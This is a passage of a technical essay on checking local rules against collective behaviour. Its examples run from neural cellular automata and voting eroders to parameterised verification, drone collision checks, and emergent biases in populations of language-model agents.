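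These predictions depend above all on the shared base. Hartl and colleagues do not expect a direction to transfer between independently trained automata. One reason is that hidden channels can be mixed without changing the automaton's behavior. Suppose an edit adds ΔC to the weights that update the hidden channels. In an equivalent automaton whose hidden channels are mixed by a matrix M, the same edit is MΔC, so adding ΔC would have a different effect. Independently trained automata can also differ in ways that no mixing would undo. The study used only one base, and repeating it with several would show whether such directions are common.

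The tests also cover only a small region of weight space. All the figures are emojis grown on a 67×67 grid, and the size scores measure them at the end of growth, not thousands of steps later. With only two dials, 16 runs at each of many settings cover the possibilities fairly well, but they don't show what a third dial would do or whether a stretched figure would withstand damage.

Other ways of steering an automaton also work best close to what it was trained on. *Neural Cellular Automata Manifold* (Hernandez Ruiz, Vilalta and Moreno-Noguer, 2020) describes a network that turns a code of 512 numbers into the weights of an automaton. It could represent 50,000 small photographs, and new codes based on existing ones produced sensible new images. *A 211K Parameter Foundation Model* (Kalkhof, Ihm and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed weights and gives the cells a task vector that determines which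 organ to outline in a CT scan. The average overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.845 for 15 structures used in training and 0.604 for six others. Of those six, the left lower lobe of the lung scored 0.730, probably helped by training on other lobes, while the stomach scored 0.492.

### Resizing the network

A network of a different size has to be trained again, so no direction in weight space leads from the old rule to the new one. But size itself may help predict motion, which often appears in textures made by neural cellular automata even though nobody trained them to move. In *Emergent Dynamics in Neural Cellular Automata*, Xu, Pajouheshgar and Süsstrunk trained 512 automata, each to produce one of four textures, with 16 channel counts from 8 to 128 and eight hidden-layer sizes from 16 to 128. They ran each automaton for 3,200 steps, then measured the visible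 motion over the next 3,200.

Textures did not move whenever the network had fewer hidden units than channels, and they barely moved when it had fewer than two hidden units per channel. For example, a texture moved with 24 channels and 96 hidden units but not with 96 channels and 128 hidden units.

Simple algebra explains only part of this. With D hidden units, one update can change a cell's state along at most D independent directions, apart from a constant term. If there are more channels than hidden units, some combinations of channels cannot respond to the neighbours. But a network with 96 channels and 80 hidden units produces a texture that stays still, even though it has up to 80 usable directions, compared with at most 24 in the moving example.

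A high ratio of hidden units to channels does not guarantee motion. The growing NCA of 2020 has eight hidden units per channel, yet training can make it hold a still picture. The 512 models include only one training run for each combination of texture and size, so random variation in training may have blurred the thresholds.

No later study seems to have retested the ratio. *Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) cites the work as evidence of spontaneous motion, a weaker claim. The 2026 survey *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata* describes a design with no hidden layer and as few as 68 parameters, to which the ratio does not apply. The threshold of two is a reasonable first guess for similar texture models, but a resized model still has to be run to check the prediction.

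### Small edits and long rollouts

*Low-Rank Adaptation of Neural Fields* (2025) encodes small changes to an image as low-rank edits to the weights of the network that represents it. Such a network computes each pixel in one pass, but an automaton applies its edited weights at every step. A small one-step difference between the old and new rules can therefore grow exponentially over a rollout, as it can with a distilled rule.

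We may learn little about an edit's effect from its size. For example, suppose a cell's state is a single number x, and its next state is the smaller of 1 and ax, where a is a weight. Suppose x starts at 0.01.

1. With a = 0.99, the state shrinks at every step and approaches 0.
2. With a = 1.01, it grows by 1% per step and reaches 1 after 463 steps.
3. The two rules never differ by more than 0.02 in one step from the same state. Even after 96 steps, their states are only 0.004 and 0.026.

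A test at step 96 would therefore show almost no difference between two rules with opposite long-run behaviour. The behaviour changes as the parameter a passes 1, where 0 stops attracting nearby states. This is a bifurcation, a point at which a small change in a parameter alters which resting states or cycles exist, or whether they are stable. The splitting direction for emojis also has a threshold. Each figure splits reliably only above a certain strength, which varies between figures but is at least about 2.

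*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for the resting states and cycles of certain ReLU recurrent networks, and for the range of weights over which each is stable. A growing NCA on a 72×72 grid has more than 660,000 ReLU units, so a complete map of its resting states, cycles and stability ranges is probably impractical.

A bifurcation can also improve one behaviour while harming another. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) describes a recurrent network learning to produce both resting states and cycles. At one bifurcation, its error on the resting states fell abruptly while its error on the cycles rose.

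### What to check again

Further training can ruin a rule that already works. Zuo and colleagues replayed one failed training run of a flower-growing NCA with synchronous updating. After 1,053 training steps, the rule grew the flower and still held it after 4,096 updates. With the final rule, from step 8,000, the flower died out within 47 updates. This is only one run, but it is a good reason to keep earlier versions of a rule and test them too.

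Other changes did less harm. When Zuo and colleagues removed the alive masks from 30 trained automata at step 96, 28 had the same outcome at step 4,096 as they did with the masks, but two that had trained with damage lost their heart picture. When every cell updated at each step, all ten automata trained with random masking and a pool of earlier results kept their pictures for 4,096 steps. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two pictures and one design, so another rule would still need to be tested.

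Changing the weights doesn't affect properties that depend only on the wiring. In a growing NCA, for example, influence still travels at most two cells per step. A changed rule will also reproduce a particular run exactly, given the same start and random masks, if it gives the same output as the old rule for every neighbourhood that occurred in that run. For a logic circuit, one can check this by recording those neighbourhoods and comparing the two rules' outputs on them. This check doesn't cover damage, which can create neighbourhoods that the original run never reached.

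Everything else that depends on the weights has to be checked again for the new rule, including the conditions of a proof, a catalogue of particles, or a coarse rule. As with a distilled rule, tests should compare the old and new rules over whole rollouts with the same starting states and random masks.

The tests should also include behaviours that the edit was not meant to change. Holding a picture, for example, is poor evidence that an automaton can repair one. The pool-trained automata of Zuo and colleagues all held their pictures, but only those that were also trained on damage repaired wounds well. Those trained on damage removed an average of 85% of the error caused by a wound to the flower and 99% for the heart, compared with −7% and 4% for those that were not.

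*Measuring Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes a way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. It runs an automaton to its final state, adds independent noise to every channel of every cell, and lets the automaton continue. This could also be a convenient way to test a rule change, by adding the same noise under the old and new rules and comparing how well the automaton recovers.

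If the edit has an adjustable strength, it also helps to test settings slightly above and below the chosen one. A sudden change in the collective's behaviour between neighbouring settings means a threshold is close, and the next small edit could cross it.

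## Deciding whether checks on the parts certify the whole

Checking one cell, or one software agent, is sometimes enough to conclude that any number of them will work together safely, depending on what the check covers. This would be faster than testing whole rollouts after every edit.

Let S be the specification for a part and G the property that the collective should have. Checks on the parts certify the whole if every collective whose parts all meet S has G, under the wiring, timing and other conditions in the claim. The claim is false if, under those conditions, even one collective lacks G although all its parts meet S.

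### Rules that work alone but fail together

One check on a cell rule is whether it erases every finite island of zeros when every cell uses it. If all cells use the same monotone binary rule and update together, and the rule passes this check, then by Toom's theorem nearly all cells stay 1 under weak enough noise.

The guarantee may disappear when cells use different rules. North-east-centre voting has three mirror images, in which a cell votes with its neighbours to the north and west, south and west, or south and east. All four rules are eroders, but Swart and colleagues conjecture that the system is unstable when each cell chooses one of the four at random, with equal probability, at every step.

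North-east-centre voting pushes a straight boundary between zeros and ones that runs from north-west to south-east towards the south-west, whichever side the zeros are on, and south-west-centre voting pushes it back. The half-turn argument for majority votes also applies to the equal mixture, so the average speed of any straight boundary is zero. Noise that produces only zeros can then make a large island of zeros grow, as it can under five-cell voting.

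The conjecture also predicts that, in unequal mixtures, stability returns as soon as two opposite rules have different probabilities. Using north-east voting 26% of the time, south-west voting 24% and the other two rules 25% each would be enough. Nobody has proved either half of the conjecture.

Some other mixtures are also provably stable. In their companion paper, Swart and colleagues proved this for a mixture of three voting rules. At every step, each cell votes with two randomly chosen neighbours out of the three to its south, west and north-east. A half-turn changes this set of neighbours, so a straight boundary can drift. The proof shows that some ones survive at noise levels up to about 8 in 10 trillion, while in simulations the limit is near 3%. Mixtures of north-east-centre voting and the cooperative rule are also stable in any proportion. Both rules hold two sides of a triangle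 of zeros still and push the third inwards.

Every rule in these mixtures meets S, so if the conjecture is right, checking for S can't distinguish mixtures that withstand noise from those that don't.

### Standing still

Random masking is a mixture too, because a cell that skips its update follows the rule "stay as you are". Gray's arguments that such skipping can destroy or create stability are convincing, but Swart and colleagues do not present them as theorems.

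A rule on a single row shows how this can happen. A cell becomes 1 if it and the three cells to its right are all 1, or if the next four cells are all 1. These two one-sets, at positions 0 to 3 and 4 to 7, don't overlap, so the rule is an eroder by Toom's criterion.

1. If all cells update, the left end of a long island of zeros moves three cells to the left at each step, and the right end moves four cells to the left. The island loses one cell per step.
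2. Now let each cell update with probability 0.5. Any of the three cells just left of the island turns to 0 if it updates. The furthest one does so half the time, which moves the end by three cells. Otherwise the next one may move it by two, and so on. The average is 3/2 + 2/4 + 1/8 = 2.125 cells per step.
3. At the right end, only four cells can turn to 1 in any step, each with probability 0.5. That end therefore moves inwards by at most two cells per step on average.
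4. The island now gains at least an eighth of a cell per step on average, so a long one is likely to grow for ever.

The same calculation predicts growth at any update probability below about 0.58. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the rule reverses the outcome, so long islands of zeros grow when every cell updates and shrink on average when only half do.

In the original rule, both ends of the island move in the same direction, and skipped updates slow the trailing end more than the leading one. Swart and colleagues conjecture that eroders remain stable when updates are skipped at random if any island can be enclosed in a shape whose sides never move outwards and together close in. They proved this for the cooperative rule at every update probability above zero, but the general conjecture is open and their contour method cannot prove it.

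A better specification for a cell might therefore say how each side of an island moves, and not merely that the island disappears.

### Settling every number of parts at once

The number of parts can matter even when they are all identical and update together. Apt and Kozen (1986), in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every design, whether a property holds for all numbers of components, even when each particular number gives a finite system that a computer could check.

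A row of n cells can imitate a Turing machine running on n places of its tape. For any given n, a computer can determine whether the machine halts without leaving those places. But there is no n for which it does so exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

Some designs have a cutoff, a size such that checking systems up to it settles the question for all larger ones. In 1995 Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved that cutoffs exist for rings of identical processes that pass a single token around. For example, checking a ring of four is enough to show that no two processes in any larger ring ever use a shared resource at the same time. The result covers claims that do not count individual steps.

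*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure for finding cutoffs in a class of systems where one action happens at a time, without requiring a ring. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) instead searches backwards from a bad state, such as two agents inside a restricted area, to find out whether any number of agents could reach it.

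*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, uses an example game that is small enough to work through by hand. A colony of agents needs guarding. Each agent starts with 2 health, and in every round it either guards or rests. An agent that guards loses 1 health. An agent that rests gains 1 if some other agent guards and loses 2 if nobody does. An agent with 1 health can only rest, and one with 0 is dead. The question is whether the agents can play in a way that keeps them all alive for ever.

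1. A single agent cannot survive. If it rests in the first round, it dies at once. If it guards, it has to rest in the second round with nobody on guard, and dies then.
2. Two agents can. In the first round A guards and B rests, which leaves them with 1 and 3. In the second they swap, and both are back at 2. They can repeat this for ever.
3. Any larger number can too. Every extra agent copies A. In this game an agent's health depends on which actions took place, but not on how many agents took each one, so the copies change nothing for A and B.

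Checking one agent and two agents is therefore enough to know the answer for a colony of any size. Kouvaros and colleagues call such a number, which is 2 here, an emergence threshold. Testing only one agent would have given the wrong answer for every colony of two or more, even though all the agents follow the same rules.

### Swarms with neural controllers

In the full version of the game, a neural network determines whether each agent volunteers to guard. Kouvaros and colleagues reduce questions about any number of such agents to checks on systems with a bounded number of agents. Tools that turn a network into linear constraints can then do those checks. Earlier methods, including the one in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues), worked only when the number of agents was known in advance.

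The new method covers only claims about a fixed number of steps, because the question without a time limit is undecidable for these systems. It also requires that agents respond to which actions occurred, not to how many agents took them. The copying argument depends on this requirement, which excludes most cellular automata. For example, a cell that takes a majority vote has to count its neighbours, so adding copies of one neighbour could change the result.

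*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) addresses the time limit for systems of neural agents that have memory. Its method can check, for example, whether an agent will always stay in a safe region. One of its techniques searches for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant can prove a property for all future time but, unlike a cutoff, doesn't extend the proof to a larger number of agents. The method also requires the whole system to be piecewise linear, which allows ReLU networks but rules out many other kinds of agent.

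### Putting the neighbours into the specification

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to prove things about a collective one part at a time. Each part must satisfy a guarantee about its state at step t + 1, assuming its neighbours satisfied theirs at step t. If all the guarantees hold at the start, they hold at every later step, however many parts there are.

The one-step delay matters. If two components each promised only to output 0 whenever the other outputs 0 at the same moment, both could output 1 forever without breaking their promises. Cellular automata have this delay built in.

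Rule 184, the traffic model, has a simple guarantee of this kind. If no two cars are in adjacent cells, every car has an empty cell ahead of it, so they all move one cell to the right and none become adjacent. This holds for a row or ring of any length. But it depends on each car moving at the same time as the one ahead. Under random masking, the cell that a car is leaving may skip its update while the cell ahead does not. Both cells then hold a 1, so the guarantee fails after a single step.

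Machines can also exchange guarantees while they operate. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested this on up to eight drones flying together outdoors. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, then broadcast the box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it took avoiding action.

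Eight drones form 28 pairs. If the boxes don't overlap in any pair and every drone stays inside its box, no two drones can collide in that time. The check doesn't depend on how a drone's controller works, so in principle it would also work for a neural controller, provided the box is right. Phillips and colleagues calculated the boxes from a simple model of motion based on the drone's current velocity, and allowed for GPS error.

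The drones had no collisions in 140 drone flights, including six swarm flights of eight drones each. A check took about half a second, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500 milliseconds. Communication is also the weakest part of the guarantee, because a drone cannot compare its box with one it never received. Such results are uncommon. Of 330 recent swarm papers the researchers surveyed, only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% had one with more than three aircraft.

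Collisions suit this method because they involve only two drones at a time. The method is not suited to predicting whether a population will settle on one of two options, because examining any one pair of members can't determine that.

### Bias in populations of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied that kind of question by having agents that each run a language model play the naming game. At each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick a name from the same list. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points; otherwise, both lose 50. An agent's prompt includes its last five interactions but not the fact that it belongs to a population.

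The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly in populations of 24 agents running the same model. These populations settled on a single name, as did populations of up to 200 agents in further tests.

With only two names, Q and M, none of the four models showed a statistically significant preference on its first choice. Llama 3.1, for example, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. Yet in 40 runs per model, the populations favoured one name over the other.

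The bias came from how the agents responded to experience. Averaged over the memories an agent was likely to have, Llama 3.1 chose M 48.7% of the time in its second interaction and 56.3% in its third. Two memories that are mirror images of each other show the imbalance:

| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 84.8% of the time |
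| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45.1% of the time |

An agent that treated the two names alike would have the same percentage in both rows. Saying that unbiased individuals produced a biased group is therefore slightly misleading. The individuals were unbiased when their memories were empty, which was the only condition in the individual test. With 10,000 trials, that test would also usually miss an initial preference of half a percentage point, but the later shift to 56.3% is much larger than that.

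Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) followed up with *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then used these records to simulate populations without running the model at every turn. The simulations agreed closely with populations of real language-model agents.

The follow-up tested Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words. In populations of 24, interaction sometimes amplified the individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For the words "her" and "his", all four models had almost the same individual tendency, but populations of Qwen and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". An individual test that gives the same result for all four models cannot predict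 which word a population will choose.

### Measuring a part in its surroundings

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, November 2026) compared individual measurements with group outcomes more directly. Baumann and Starnini placed 1,000 agents running a small Mistral model on three simulated social networks. Each agent saw one of four political posts and how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it.

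They first measured a single agent, asking it 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of contacts who had shared. The answers depended on more than the fraction who had shared. The agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had.

An agent gets another chance to share whenever more of its contacts do, so the chance for a single decision can be misleading. If f₁, f₂, … are its chances of sharing when one contact has shared, then two, and so on, the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

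1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

An agent that declines nine times out of ten at each stage will still have shared 41% of the time after five.

Predictions from the full set of measurements closely matched the simulated populations, with small deviations for two posts. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the measurements over different numbers of contacts, the predictions got worse. On a sparse network, a post about gun rights spread from fewer than 2% of agents to about 73%, but predictions from the averaged measurements did not show this spread at all. For the other three posts, averaging made the predicted spread too large. The error disappears if every agent has the same number of contacts, and it grows as the numbers become more unequal. No single correction factor can remove it, because its size and direction also depend on the post.

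The researchers acknowledge that the good match was unsurprising. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the measurements covered everything that could affect a decision. The failure of the averages is more informative because it shows how much a reasonable-looking summary can leave out.

### Whether the parts suffice

None of these cases shows that the parts are insufficient. The local rule, wiring, timing, starting state and noise together determine what a collective does, or at least how likely each outcome is, so anyone who knew them all could in principle work this out. The simulations by Flint and colleagues and the predictions by Baumann and Starnini show that this can work in practice.

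But a specification contains much less than a complete description. "Shows no preference on its first choice" describes an agent's behaviour in one situation. If the agent chooses between two names and remembers up to five interactions, a complete description of its behaviour has 1,365 entries, one for each possible memory. With ten names, the number Ashery and colleagues used in their main experiment, each interaction has 100 possible results, and the agent has more than 10 billion possible memories. Nobody can test that many entries, so any check on an individual agent has to be a sample or a summary.

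A complete description of a small enough part is easy to get, but it still may not be enough to predict what the whole will do. The table for rule 110 has only eight rows, yet no algorithm can answer every question about the rule's long-run behaviour.

Checks on the parts certify the whole only when the specification covers every situation in which the collective can place a part, and there is a proof that the specification implies the collective property. The traffic rule meets both conditions under synchronous updating, while the first-choice test for language models meets neither.

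### What a check on the collective must add

Where those conditions fail, someone has to test the collective itself, letting the parts respond to one another long enough to reach the situations that matter. One practical method is to record the memories or neighbourhoods that arise in group runs, then test single parts in those situations. In the naming game, this method would have revealed the bias by the third interaction.

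Timing has to vary as well, through the update probability for cells, and through the order of actions and the message delay for agents. Phillips and colleagues had to discard boxes that arrived too late to be valid. A simulation with instant messages would not have shown this problem.

Testing one group size is not enough either. Flint and colleagues simulated GPT-4o agents choosing between the words "White" and "African" at four population sizes. From the smallest population to the largest, the share of runs that ended on "African" was 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%. For another pair of words, Llama populations reversed the individual preference only if they had at least six members. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

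Cooperation can also depend on group size. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) compared groups of 4 and 64 agents in games where each agent chooses whether to cooperate. When agents copied the highest-scoring strategies, large groups tended towards poor collective outcomes. Some models that rank highly on standard individual tests produced strategies that undermined cooperation once many agents used them.

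Tests should include unbalanced starting states. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes groups of 50 agents, each supporting one of two opinions. A group that settles on one opinion from an even split can settle on the other if enough members hold it at the start. A test that always began with an even split would miss this.

Finally, the test needs some members that differ from the rest or do not follow the rules. Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. The share of these agents needed to change the whole population's choice ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name was in use. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker name without any such agents, so their initial agreement was not stable.

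Passing a test on the whole group doesn't certify the parts. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation in simulated groups declined and then levelled off, as it does among people. But the agents varied less than people do and responded differently to their neighbours' latest actions. Two collectives can therefore behave alike in one experiment while following different local rules, and they could behave differently on a new network or with new payoffs.
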